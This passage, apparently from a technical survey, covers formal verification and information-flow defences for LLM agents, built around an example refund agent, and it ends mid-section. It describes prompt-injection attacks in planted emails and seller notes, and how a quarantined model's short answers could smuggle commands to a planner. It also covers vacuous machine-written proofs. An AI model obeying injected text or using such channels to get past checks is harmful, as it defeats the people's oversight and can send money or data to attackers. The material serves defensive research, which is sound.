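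Yang and colleagues worried about unexpected failures, but synonyms can also cause false proofs. If the property forbids "cross the road" while cars are passing, and the plan uses "walk across the road", the checker finds no violation because the forbidden symbol never occurs. Wrongly merging "request approval" with "receive approval" could also produce a false proof. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a fixed vocabulary. A language model proposes the requirements of a task, and ordinary code rejects any that mention an unknown tool or fact. This prevents the model from introducing a second name for a tool, though it can still propose the wrong requirement.

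### Marks for untrusted data

Another approach records only whether untrusted data influenced the text and ignores what the text means. Security researchers call this information-flow control, or taint tracking. Its main use in agents is to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a planner called FIDES, which works as follows:

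1. Every piece of data that a tool returns gets a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted.
2. Data derived from several pieces gets the least trusted of their labels, so T combined with U gives U. A model's response inherits the labels of everything in its prompt.
3. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy permits a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and its arguments are all trusted.

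With these rules alone, one untrusted email in the transcript would block every later transfer. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. If the user asks for a summary of three emails in a Slack message, the planner calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable, which the planner passes to `send_message` without reading the contents. The policy can permit this message because its recipient comes from the user's request and is trusted, even though its body is untrusted.

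CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in the same year, also uses a planning model and a quarantined model. The planner writes the whole plan as a restricted Python program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that the main difference is that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES may open a variable, which makes its own context untrusted.

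Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the number of successful injections and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged equally over the four areas. The middle row is a planner that can pass variables along but cannot read their contents.

| Planner | Injections, no policy | Injections, policy | Tasks, no policy | Tasks, policy |
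|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The zeros come with two qualifications. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, which a real developer wouldn't know in advance. They also left out attacks that only change the wording of a text without altering the agent's actions or leaking data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16% more tasks than the basic planner under the same policy, compared with 8% more with GPT-4o.

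Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo injections with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES, CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30%. Nikolaou and colleagues reran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. Another 22 tasks failed under both CaMeL and Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of it because the plan did not do what the user wanted, so a better planning model would probably help.

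Kolluri and colleagues also argue that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is, because in practice it would ask a human to confirm each consequential action. Their planner can instead ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, so endorsing one email with ten tasks replaces ten approvals. The planner needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than earlier designs. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so the user has to notice any task that doesn't belong.

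A mark suits model checking because it is one yes-or-no fact, however long the text. Nikolaou and colleagues turn each CaMeL plan into a finite state machine with such marks and check it before any tool runs. In their example, a plan reads messages from a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a direct message to that address. The plan fails the check that every direct message goes to a trusted recipient, because anyone who posts in the channel could have supplied the address. Each new plan needs its own check, whereas the refund agent's finite model covers everything its scaffold can do.

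Marks also have to carry over between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies injections that start in a database and pass from agent to agent. If the refund agent's summary reaches the second model without its mark, that model's scaffold will treat a stranger's text as if the refund agent had written it.

FIDES tracks data that flows directly into a tool call, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues also warn against relying too much on probabilistic detectors to upgrade data from untrusted to trusted, since the guarantee is then only as reliable as the detector.

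### Short answers from a quarantined model

Sometimes the planner needs information from an untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. In FIDES, the quarantined model can return the answer as a boolean, which the planner may read. The answer's label includes its type, and types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from booleans to enumerations to strings. A policy may accept an untrusted boolean where it would reject an untrusted string.

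An answer chosen from k values carries at most log₂ k bits, and n such answers carry at most n log₂ k. A boolean carries at most one bit. Eight answers with three options each have 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, or about 12.7 bits. Fifty tokens of free text can carry about 880 bits, which is enough for instructions to the planner.

The limit applies to the total, so a long list of short answers can exceed it. If the options are the letters of the alphabet, a list of forty answers can spell out a command. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a similar design that bans free text between the two models, and it caps the length of lists for this reason. The scaffold should also check that each answer is one of the allowed options instead of relying on the provider's schema enforcement. The AgentDojo evaluation doesn't cover this part of FIDES, because Costa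 and colleagues left constrained answers out of the planner they tested.

A short answer limits how much information an attacker can pass on, but the attacker may still choose the answer. For example, an email can trick the quarantined model into reporting a meeting request that isn't there. The finite model therefore treats the answer as an arbitrary choice among its k possible values, so a safety proof does not depend on the answer being correct.

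### Messages from the refund agent

The refund agent can combine a verdict with a mark. `send_message` gets a `kind` field with three values, and the scaffold writes the sensitive sentences itself.

| Kind | What the scaffold tests | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| `refund_paid` | A refund has gone out in this run | A fixed sentence with the order and amount from the scaffold's records |
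| `refund_waiting` | A refund is waiting for a human | A fixed sentence with the order number |
| `other` | The mark for untrusted data is off | The model's own text |

If a message fails either of the first two tests, the scaffold rejects it and returns the reason to the model. If it fails the third, a staff member reads it before it goes out.

The verifier has to decide what sets the mark. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, but the refund agent's user is a stranger. If customer text counted as untrusted, the mark would be on from the first message of every run, and staff would have to read everything. The mark is more useful for third-party text, such as a note from an outside seller that `lookup_order` might return with an order record. The scaffold turns the mark on when such a note enters the transcript and leaves it on, because every later prompt includes the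 note. If the scaffold instead hides the note in a variable, as FIDES would, the mark stays off and few messages need review.

The final answer needs the same treatment as `other`, since the customer receives that text too. Otherwise, the checker would soon find a counterexample in which a lookup returns a seller's note and the final answer repeats it.

The message class splits into three, which takes the alphabet from 12 classes to 14, and the mark becomes part of the state. The checker can then prove two things:

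- The fixed sentence about a paid refund goes out only after the payment.
- No text that the model wrote after reading a seller's note reaches the customer unless a member of staff has read it.

The check can't prove that the agent never falsely promises a refund, because the model can choose `other` while the mark is off and write "Your $150 is on its way". Removing `other` and the free-text final answer would prevent this, but the agent could then answer only questions the shop had anticipated.

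A second mark could protect privacy. The agent's rules don't stop it from looking up another customer's order, so the scaffold could set this mark whenever that happens and then withhold all free text. FIDES similarly permits a message only if everyone who receives it may read the data used to write it. A shop that doesn't want a guarantee about message content can keep the twelve classes.

### Truth, politeness and other judgements

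Sorting texts into classes, whether finitely or infinitely many, cannot separate true messages from false ones, because truth also depends on the world. "Your parcel left yesterday" may be true on Tuesday and false on Thursday. The scaffold can check a narrow statement against its own records, as it does for the `refund_paid` sentence, but it cannot check everything a model might write. Tang and colleagues similarly note that detecting hallucination usually takes outside facts, context or human judgement.

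Politeness depends on the reader. A verifier can define the class "texts that this classifier labels polite", and a proof about it would be valid, but customers might still find those texts rude. The same goes for whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear. In each case, the checker can prove only that a test came before the action:

| What the shop wants | What the checker can prove |
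|---|---|
| The message is polite | Every free-text message passed a politeness classifier before it went out |
| The summary is faithful | Every quotation in it passed an exact comparison with the source |
| The reviewer understood the refund | The reviewer clicked "approve" on a screen that showed the order and amount |

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) suggests asking, before giving a step to a language model, whether checking the result is easier than producing it. If it isn't, the check amounts to human judgement. When the effect is also irreversible, the paper recommends human approval or no language model at runtime. An email to a customer is irreversible, so a shop that needs a guarantee about the tone or truth of its emails must have someone read them before sending them.

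## What a proof over the finite classes establishes

Suppose the checker searches the refund agent's finite model, with its twelve classes, and finds no run that breaks the approval property. This proves the property for the model, which is a graph of counters and flags. The real agent has a transcript, a database of orders and a language model that can return any text. The result carries over to the real agent if the finite model can match every step the agent can take, whatever text caused it.

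### Matching every step

The classical form of the argument comes from Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*. It uses a function h that maps each real state to the finite state representing it. For the refund agent, h drops the transcript and keeps five things: the number of model calls used, the number of unusable outputs in a row, and whether a refund is waiting, a human has approved one, or one has gone out. The argument needs three conditions:

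1. If the real agent can start in state s, the finite model can start in h(s).
2. If the real agent can go from s to s′ in one step, the finite model can go from h(s) to h(s′) in one step.
3. If a real step breaks the property, the matching finite step breaks it too.

The 1994 paper meets the third condition by stating properties in terms of the abstract values. The refund agent meets it because the property depends only on whether the amount is above $100 and whether the call matches the approved one, and each refund class records both.

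The proof then takes five steps:

1. Take any run of the real agent, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ, with whatever texts the language model returned along the way.
2. By the first condition, h(s₀) is a starting state of the finite model.
3. By the second, the finite model can go from h(s₀) to h(s₁), then to h(s₂), and so on. So h(s₀) → h(s₁) → … → h(sₙ) is one of its runs.
4. If the real run broke the property at some step, the finite run would break it at the same step, by the third condition.
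5. The checker covered every run of the finite model and found no violation, so the real run has none either.

Here is one real run next to the finite run that matches it. The last column gives the five recorded facts in the order above.

| Real agent | Finite model | Finite state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model looks up order 17 | Lookup, own order | 1, 0, no, no, no |
| Model requests $150 on order 17, scaffold holds it | Refund, own order, above $100, no match | 2, 0, yes, no, no |
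| Human approves | Approval | 2, 0, no, yes, no |
| Model returns an empty reply | Malformed | 3, 1, no, yes, no |
| Model requests $150 on order 17 again, scaffold pays | Refund, own order, above $100, match | 4, 0, no, yes, yes |
| Model writes "Your refund is on its way" | Final answer | 5, 0, no, yes, yes; the run ends |

The same finite run also matches a run with a $700 refund on another of the customer's orders and a differently worded goodbye.

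The language model's text matters only in the second condition. The classifier puts every text in exactly one class, and the finite model has a step for every class that can occur in a given state, so every step a text causes has a match in the finite model.

The second condition also applies to steps the language model doesn't take. The finite model needs a step for each event such as a human rejecting a refund, a lookup failing, or a payment request timing out. Suppose the server restarts mid-run, and the scaffold reloads the transcript but sets `refund_sent` back to "no". If the finite model has no restart step, the checker can prove the limit of one refund per run even though the real agent pays twice.

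Extra steps in the finite model do not invalidate the proof, so Clarke and colleagues, in the 1994 paper, build a somewhat larger model directly from the program's text when building the smallest one that meets the conditions would take too much computation. They used this method to verify a circuit design with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2002) distinguishes weak preservation, in which claims true of the finite model are true of the real system, from strong preservation, in which claims false of the finite model are also false of the real system. Strong preservation needs a finite model with no extra steps, and Clarke and colleagues found that this generally leaves little room to simplify.

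### Claims that carry over and claims that don't

The 1994 theorem covers every claim that the temporal logic can express using only "on all runs". The finite model includes every run of the real agent, so any claim true of all the model's runs is true of all the agent's runs. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth show in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models satisfy the same claims of this kind exactly when each can match the other's steps.

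| Claim about the refund agent | Form | Does a proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 goes out unless a human approved that exact call | All runs, safety | Yes |
| Every run ends | All runs, liveness | Yes |
| An approved $150 refund can go out | Some run | No |
| The agent can always take another step | Some next step from every state | No |
| What a customer reads doesn't depend on other customers' records | Two runs compared | No |

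The finite model contains a run in which an approved refund goes out, but this proves little about the real agent, because the finite model may also contain runs that the agent lacks. Replaying the run with a stub in place of the language model shows whether the scaffold permits it. Finding out whether a particular language model ever repeats its call after the approval requires tests with that model.

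If the finite model has no run in which a refund above $100 goes out, however, the real agent can never pay one, and the programmer learns that the agent is useless.

**Freedom from deadlock.** Suppose the page where staff review refunds can't display amounts above $1,000. If the language model requests a $5,000 refund, no reviewer can decide on it, and the real agent is stuck. The finite model has one waiting state for all held refunds, and that state has a way out because a reviewer can decide on smaller refunds, such as $150. The checker would wrongly report that the agent can always proceed.

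Clarke and colleagues advise proving a stronger claim instead, that something useful happens on every run. For the refund agent, this means that a decision follows every held refund. Their logic describes only infinite runs, so a check would miss the real run that stops while waiting for a decision. The finite model therefore needs a step for "nobody has decided yet" that leads back to the waiting state. The checker then reports a run that waits forever, which is a real fault.

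Suppose two runs differ only in another customer's address. If the model copies that address into its final answer, the answers differ between the runs. Both answers are in the class "final answer", so the runs look identical in the finite model.

Arbitrary choice hides a second kind of dependence. The finite model allows the same classes whatever the other records contain, while a real model might refuse refunds exactly when some other customer has complained. Replacing the comparison with a stricter claim about single runs avoids both problems. The privacy mark does this by blocking all free text once the agent has looked up somebody else's order, and "no free text goes out while the mark is on" is an ordinary safety property.

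The same limit applies to research on agents that share data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) proves safety theorems about the recorded reads and writes of several agents. The theorems don't constrain the written values, so they don't require a model to give the same output twice. But the paper acknowledges that its detector can't tell whether an agent would have written something else after reading different data, because that would mean comparing the recorded run with one that never happened.

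### An arbitrary model can refuse forever

A liveness proof over the finite classes carries over to the system with free-text outputs, but such proofs are hard to get because the language model may produce any class at each step. For example, the claim that every customer receives a final answer fails because the language model may refuse three times in a row, which ends the run.

The usual remedy in model checking is a fairness assumption. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a specification in TLA+, a language for modelling systems, as consisting of the permitted starting states, the permitted steps and the fairness assumptions. The fairness assumptions exclude runs in which nothing happens or only irrelevant events repeat. Weak fairness means that a step that stays possible from some point on must eventually occur. Strong fairness extends this requirement to any step that becomes possible again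 and again.

If an agent has no limits and reports each malformed output to the model before asking again, the model can return a final answer at every model call, but not while the scaffold is reporting an error. Weak fairness therefore doesn't guarantee a final answer, but strong fairness does. The fairness assumption has to be about final answers specifically, because a model could make lookups forever, returning only usable outputs, and never answer.

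A fairness assumption doesn't help the refund agent's customers, because it restricts only infinite runs and the scaffold gives up after three bad outputs. An assumption strong enough to help would need a numeric bound, such as "the model gives a final answer within 8 calls", which is nearly the claim being proved.

Bounds work better here. With the limit of eight calls, a run can continue forever only by waiting for a reviewer. The verifier can rule this out by assuming that a reviewer eventually decides, which is a weak fairness assumption about staff. The programmer can also rule it out by making the scaffold reject a held refund after 24 hours. Each wait follows a model call, so there are at most eight waits, and every run then ends within eight days plus the time for calls and tools, if these also have time limits.

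Guaranteeing that every customer gets a reply requires one more change to the scaffold. When a run would otherwise end without a final answer, the scaffold now sends a fixed sentence saying that a colleague will write, and opens a ticket. Every run therefore ends with either a final answer or the fixed sentence, and this can be proved without any assumption about the model.

Most work on agents avoids the problem by proving only safety properties. *TraceFix* (2026) models each language model decision with an either/or construct, and the checker follows both branches even if a given model would nearly always take one. It declares the agents' processes fair by convention, but this doesn't affect the results because it checks only safety properties. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* identifies the model's freedom to refuse to act as the only gap in its combined guarantee, and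 leaves it to a runtime check at the end of the session.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) instead assumes, in its proofs about workflows, that a model step achieves its specified result whenever its preconditions hold. For the refund agent, this would mean assuming that the model requests the right refund when asked. Under this assumption, one can prove that a workflow's steps fit together, for instance that earlier steps produce every result a later step needs. Such a proof is useful to a designer, but it gives no protection against a model that violates the assumption.

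### Containment Verification

Moon and Varshney apply the same matching argument to a real software framework, PocketFlow, using a Dafny proof instead of a search. The policy for its four kinds of action caps the number of steps, in addition to the limits on file reads and tool calls described earlier.

They describe each step by the state before it (s), the model's action (a), the resulting boundary event (e) and the state afterwards (s′). A boundary event is an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or a "no effect" event if the framework rejects the action. The policy is a predicate Π(s, a, e, s′). For the refund agent, it would require that if e is a payment of more than $100, then s holds an approval for exactly that order and amount.

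The theorem involves an abstract specification and a more detailed model of the framework's dispatch loop. It assumes that

- the specification satisfies the policy for every sequence of actions
- the two models start in related states
- for every step of the detailed model, the specification has a step with the same action, a related event and a related state afterwards
- whenever the specification's step satisfies the policy, so does the detailed step that it matches.

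It follows, by the same induction as before, that the detailed model satisfies the policy at every step, no matter who or what chooses the actions. This includes a language model that adapts to what it reads, because its choices on any one run form a single sequence of actions, and the theorem covers every sequence.

The main difference from the refund agent's model is that the two levels share one type of action. File paths remain strings of any length rather than being sorted into classes. Dafny proves that the starting state is safe and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, so it doesn't have to check the strings one by one. Somebody has to supply the invariant for this proof. A model checker doesn't need a supplied invariant, but it does need the finite alphabet.

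Dafny also compiles the verified source to Python, so the dispatch loop that runs is generated from the code the proof covers. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes a much larger use of Dafny, an authorization engine that AWS spent four years building. The engine behaves the same as its predecessor and handles a billion requests a second.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow, in a seven-phase pipeline. This is less risky than it sounds, since Dafny rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. It can't reject a policy that demands too little, however, so Moon and Varshney added safeguards. The phase that writes the safety property doesn't see the framework's code, which prevents it from restating what the code already does. Each specification also has to pass three tests:

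1. It must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
2. With the invariant emptied out, the proof must fail.
3. With a deliberate modelling error in the proof file, the proof must fail.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times over two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the dispatch loop passed the three tests, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path to prove everything required. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. This shows that the approach works on a minimal framework with two small workflows. They leave open whether it extends to interfaces with dozens of actions.

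The result depends on the two assumptions named earlier, that every effect passes through the typed interface and that the parser delivers a well-formed action. The policy must also express what people want, and the mappings between the two models must be right. One must also trust the Dafny verifier and compiler. The proof does not cover concurrency, timing or operating system faults. How much the proof guarantees also depends on the interface. If one of the actions were "run this shell command", the proof would establish almost nothing about what the command does.

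### Proofs about nothing

Some of the specifications were vacuous, true only because they applied to nothing. The document-retrieval workflow records each document it reads in a list called `docs_read` and checks it against `allowed_docs`. The template for the safety property had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools` instead of these lists.

When the pipeline had access to the code while writing the property, it identified the mismatch and left `tool_calls` empty throughout. The claim "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read. When the pipeline didn't have access to the code, it treated reading a document as a tool call, so the property did restrict what the agent read, although it described those reads as tool calls. Both versions passed all three tests. Moon and Varshney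 propose also testing that each part of the safety property applies to something in at least one reachable state.

In an older example, from the 1994 paper, a multiplier's specification required that when the circuit signalled completion, it had either reported an overflow or produced the right result. A circuit that always reported an overflow would have passed. Clarke and colleagues therefore added two claims about when the overflow signal must and must not appear, and checked them with a different abstraction.

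The refund agent's approval property would be vacuous if the verifier had left out the class "matches the approved call" and every refund above $100 stayed on hold. One can test for this by asking the checker to prove that no refund above $100 ever goes out, which should be false. The checker should return a counterexample with two model calls and an approval. If it reports a proof instead, either the finite model or the scaffold's rules are wrong.

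*RECEIPT* (2026), which checks a protocol for agents that run programs in a terminal, includes tests of this kind. The protocol violates five of seven properties without its rules and none with them. Three useful behaviours, such as interrupting a program, are still reachable with the rules in place.

### Oracle traces

One can also represent arbitrary choice by fixing the entire sequence of answers in advance and proving the property for every such sequence. This gives the same guarantee as branching at each call. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, calls the sequence an oracle trace. Fixing the trace makes the run deterministic because it contains everything that the program's state doesn't determine: the language models' responses, the results of random choices, human decisions, clock times, and the order in which several agents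 take their turns.

Sterling's design is for several agents working on shared data. For example, one agent may spend $45,000 of a $100,000 budget and another $60,000. Either purchase is fine alone, but if both agents act at once, they overspend by $5,000. In his architecture, agents only propose changes. A central component of ordinary code computes the state a proposal would produce, checks it against a list of invariants, and adopts it only if every check passes. The theorem is that if the starting state satisfies the invariants, then for every oracle trace, every reachable state does too. Since the trace includes the order of turns, this covers every way two agents could collide.

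The theorem is believable largely because it follows almost immediately from the design, in which no state becomes current without passing the tests. The written proofs are weaker evidence than Moon and Varshney's. Sterling says that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing them and that he caught errors in earlier versions. When a human can override the system, invariants hold only if every human decision preserves them, and all activity has to stop until the human has decided.

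His invariants depend only on the state, so checking the approval property requires a state that stores both the payments made and the approvals given. The invariant is then that every payment above $100 has a matching approval. The scaffold would have to contact the payment service only after the new state passes this test, because the test can't reverse a payment already sent.

For someone testing an agent, a trace is mainly useful as a script. The run in the table above corresponds to the trace "lookup, $150 refund, human approves, empty reply, $150 refund, final answer". A stub that returns these answers in order reproduces the run exactly every time, and any counterexample the checker prints can be replayed the same way.

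### Testing the parser

The argument relies on the deployed parser and classifier sorting texts as the finite model assumes. This assumption is the most likely to fail because it involves messy input and code that changes often. *TLA-Verus* points out that nothing forces anyone to update the model when the code changes.

**Fuzzing.** A program called a fuzzer can generate the random and damaged responses that programmers use to check that the classifier never crashes. A stronger test uses such responses to check the second condition of the proof directly:

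1. Pick a reachable state of the finite model and set up the real scaffold in a state that maps to it.
2. Feed the scaffold a raw response, either one made for a particular class or a recorded one with random damage.
3. Let the scaffold take one step, with stubs in place of the tools that record what it tries to do.
4. Map the new state back with h.
5. Check that the finite model has this step and that the recorded effects are the ones it predicts.

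Some kinds of damaged output are worth testing systematically. For example, the arguments `{"order":17,"amount":150}` have 25 characters, so they can be cut short in 24 ways. If a lenient parser adds the missing bracket, three of the 24 become valid refunds, of $1, $15 and $150. The classifier should label all 24 as truncated or malformed.

Repeated fields are another good test. In `{"order":17,"amount":50,"amount":900}`, some JSON parsers keep the first amount and others keep the last. If the classifier reads 50 and the payment service reads 900, $900 goes out without approval. The scaffold can prevent this by parsing the text once and passing on only the resulting values.

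*RECEIPT* comes close to such a test of steps, though for a protocol rather than a parser. Its tests run real programs in a real terminal, without a language model. In 17 cases, they reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events when the relevant rule was missing, and passed when it was present. Another 13 cases test the remaining three rules. The cases are few, but they run the real processes that the model checkers only represent.

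Real traffic will contain inputs that the programmer's fuzzing generator doesn't produce. The scaffold should log every raw response that falls through to "otherwise malformed", along with its stop reason and the classifier tests it failed. A new stop reason or a changed response format from the provider will show up first in these logs.

This does not catch responses that the classifier wrongly puts in a usable class. To look for those errors, the scaffold can log its finite state before and after each step, and a small program can check that the finite model allows the step. The scaffold could also run this check before acting and hand the run to staff if the model does not allow the step. A mismatch would then delay a customer instead of losing the shop money. Somebody should also read a random sample of the responses in the usable classes, because the class and the predicted step can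 agree and both be wrong about the text.

**Rechecking after changes.** Suppose the shop adds a tool called `issue_credit`, which pays store credit. A response that calls it was malformed before, because the tool was unknown, but is now usable. The classes have changed, so the old proof doesn't cover the new agent. The property also needs review because it mentions only `issue_refund`. The checker would still prove it for an agent that pays $900 in credit without asking anybody.

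| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| A tool, or a field in a tool's schema | The classes, the finite model, the property and the parser tests |
| The provider or the language model | The list of stop reasons and the parser tests |
| The library that parses responses | The parser tests |
| The $100 limit, the 8 calls or another rule | The finite model and the search |
| The wording of the prompt | Nothing, for a safety proof |

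People forget such steps, so the software should enforce them. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* attaches a signed bundle of evidence to each skill, and the runtime checks the bundle again at startup without relying on whoever produced it. The refund agent can use a simpler version, in which the build stores a fingerprint of the classifier's code, the tool schemas and the parsing library's version next to the proof, and the scaffold does not start if any of them has changed.

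## How branching on model output enlarges the state space

The checker must finish its search to complete a proof over the finite classes. The size of that search depends on the number of classes, how much the scaffold stores about earlier outputs, and how many agents run at once. These factors have very different effects, and the refund agent is small enough to count them exactly.

### Counting histories

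The real agent's state includes its transcript. Suppose a verifier copies this into the finite model by recording the class of every output so far, in order. Predicate abstraction left the refund agent with 12 classes, so after k calls there are 12ᵏ possible histories. For runs of up to 8 calls the total is

1 + 12 + 12² + … + 12⁸ = (12⁹ − 1) / 11 = 469,070,941.

Nearly half of these histories can't occur because they continue after a final answer. The rest include 235,794,769 histories of unfinished runs, and each further call multiplies that number by about 11.

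Recording only the names of the tools the agent has called shrinks the state space, but three tools and up to eight calls still give 9,841 sequences.

### Dropping the transcript

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* has a definition that shows why the finite model can do without the transcript. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), an agent consists of a set of states, a function p that builds a prompt from the current state, and a function h that takes the state and the model's completion and returns the next state. With a real language model the prompt matters, because the probability of each completion depends on p(s). Under arbitrary choice, any completion can follow any prompt, so the states that can follow s are

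{ h(s, c) : c is any completion },

and p no longer appears.

Now write the state as a pair (m, t), where m stands for the scaffold's counters and flags and t for the transcript. The refund agent's scaffold works out the new counters and flags from the old ones and the output's class k:

m′ = f(m, k).

Two states with the same m and different transcripts therefore have the same possible values of m′, and this remains true after every later call in the run. Since the approval property also depends only on m and k, the checker can treat the two states as one.

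The same argument lets the finite model omit more than the transcript. After a refusal, the scaffold calls a second language model, and after a truncated response, it raises the token limit. The scaffold has to store which language model to call and the current limit, but the finite model can omit both because either language model can return any class of output under any limit.

The finite model must keep every fact that the scaffold's code uses to choose a branch, such as whether the word "lawyer" has appeared or which orders the agent has already looked up. It drops the rest of the text.

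*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, defines a state as the agent's position in its workflow, its variables, and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the recent conversation. Almost any change in wording changes the hash, so these states would rarely repeat. *AgentAssay* therefore maps them to a smaller finite set of states before counting how many a test suite has reached.

Recorded conversations show the same contrast between text and state. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) analyses 1,721 conversations in which agents dealt with phone problems such as missing mobile data. The agents wrote 22,538 messages, of which 18,254 remained distinct after the researchers masked digits, identifiers and phone numbers. Yet a program that tracks the facts the next step depends on found no new decision state in the last 179 conversations.

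Such logs may not include every state. An agent that behaved differently from those in the training data reached unseen states in 24 of 114 test conversations.

### The refund agent's 162 states

Without the transcript, four facts remain.

| Fact | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls used | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| Unusable outputs in a row | 0, 1 or 2, since the third ends the run | 3 |
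| Approval | None, waiting, approved | 3 |
| Refund sent | No, yes | 2 |

A running agent therefore has at most 9 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 states. Each state has at most one transition per class, so there are at most 162 × 12 = 1,944 transitions.

The count of three approval values is correct only if the scaffold discards an earlier approval when the model requests a second large refund. If the scaffold keeps it, the matching argument's separate flags for "a refund is waiting" and "a human has approved one" are both true, which gives four approval values and 216 states.

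Many of the 162 combinations are impossible. An agent can't have produced two unusable outputs after one call. A refund can only go on hold after a usable output, so the count of unusable outputs is always zero while a human decides. Once a refund has gone out, the scaffold rejects every later one, so none can be waiting. Going through the combinations leaves 92 reachable states:

| Approval | Refund sent | Reachable states |
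|---|---|---|
| None | No | 24 |
| Waiting | No | 8 |
| Approved | No | 21 |
| None | Yes | 21 |
| Approved | Yes | 18 |
| Waiting | Yes | 0 |

The model's outputs cause 825 transitions between these states or out of the run, and the human's decisions cause another 16. The whole graph is small enough to draw on a large sheet of paper, and a checker searches it almost instantly.

The small total also helps with testing. *AgentAssay* has to estimate how many states an agent has, because open-ended agents have no natural total. The refund agent's total is known, so a tester can tell that a suite reaching 60 states has covered 65% of them.

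### What each change costs

The next table varies one factor at a time. Like 162 and 1,944, its figures are upper bounds, with transitions counted as states times classes, except in the last row.

| Change to the refund agent | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 1,944 |
| Split the 12 classes into 24 that the scaffold doesn't remember | 162 | 3,888 |
| Allow 16 model calls | 306 | 3,672 |
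| Add the mark for untrusted notes, with 14 classes | 324 | 4,536 |
| Remember which of the customer's three orders the agent has looked up | 1,296 | 18,144 |
| Keep exact amounts from $1 to $1,000, for a single order | 97,254 | 98 million |
| Remember the class of every output | 469,070,941 | 469,070,940 |

Doubling the number of output classes doubles the transitions to explore from each state but creates no new states, as long as the scaffold doesn't store which of the new classes occurred. Adding a single flag to the scaffold's memory doubles both the states and the transitions.

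The row with exact amounts shows how the two combine. A thousand amounts give a thousand classes, which would add nothing to the 162 states if the scaffold only compared each amount with $100. But the scaffold also has to store the amount that is waiting or approved, so the three approval values become 1,801: none, 900 amounts waiting and 900 approved. The predicate "matches the approved call" avoids this by recording only the result of the comparison. If the schema enumerates five amounts, the exact values are practical to store, because only $150 and $200 can need approval and the model has at most 270 states.

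The last row has one fewer transition than states because each history can be reached by only one path. The checker therefore never finds a repeated state to skip.

### Several agents at once

Suppose the shop runs three copies of the refund agent for three customers. A joint state records the state of each copy, so while all three are running there are at most

162³ = 4,251,528

states. A fourth copy would bring this to about 689 million. Transitions grow more slowly per state. The copies take turns, so from each joint state one of three copies moves, in one of 12 ways. That is 36 transitions per state, or about 153 million altogether.

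The number of possible orderings is much larger. Three runs of eight calls each can interleave in 24! / (8!)³ ways, or about 9.5 billion. The checker doesn't explore each ordering separately, because many of them reach the same joint states.

None of this is necessary for the approval property, which concerns a single run, so a proof for one copy covers any number of copies that share nothing. Concurrency matters once the copies share something. For example, a customer could open two chats about the same $90 order. The limit of one refund applies to each run, so both copies would pay, and neither payment needs approval. To find this double refund, the finite model has to contain two copies and a shared record of refunded orders.

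Preventing duplicate payments can add more states. If each copy checks the shared record before paying, both can check before either has paid. The finite model needs a separate state in each copy for the moment between the check and the payment, because another copy can act then. A model that treats the check and the payment as one step would miss the second payment.

### Forty-eight protocols in TraceFix

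*TraceFix* provides the best measurements of how large such models get for agents that work together. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a task description and writes a coordination protocol in PlusCal, a notation that resembles pseudocode and translates into TLA+. The protocol specifies which agents send which messages and when they take locks, which give one agent at a time exclusive use of a shared resource. The checker, TLC, enumerates states and transitions exhaustively (*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, 2026). If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol and tries again.

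A reviewer's choice between approving and asking for revisions becomes an either/or construct with two branches, and TLC follows both under every possible order of the other agents' steps. The model omits the text of the review.

The 48 tasks, such as sharing a build server or laboratory instruments, each involve three to seven agents. The final protocols have between 30 and 7.7 million distinct states. TLC checked each one in under 60 seconds, and half of them in under a second.

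Tasks that involve only locks show the effect of adding agents most clearly:

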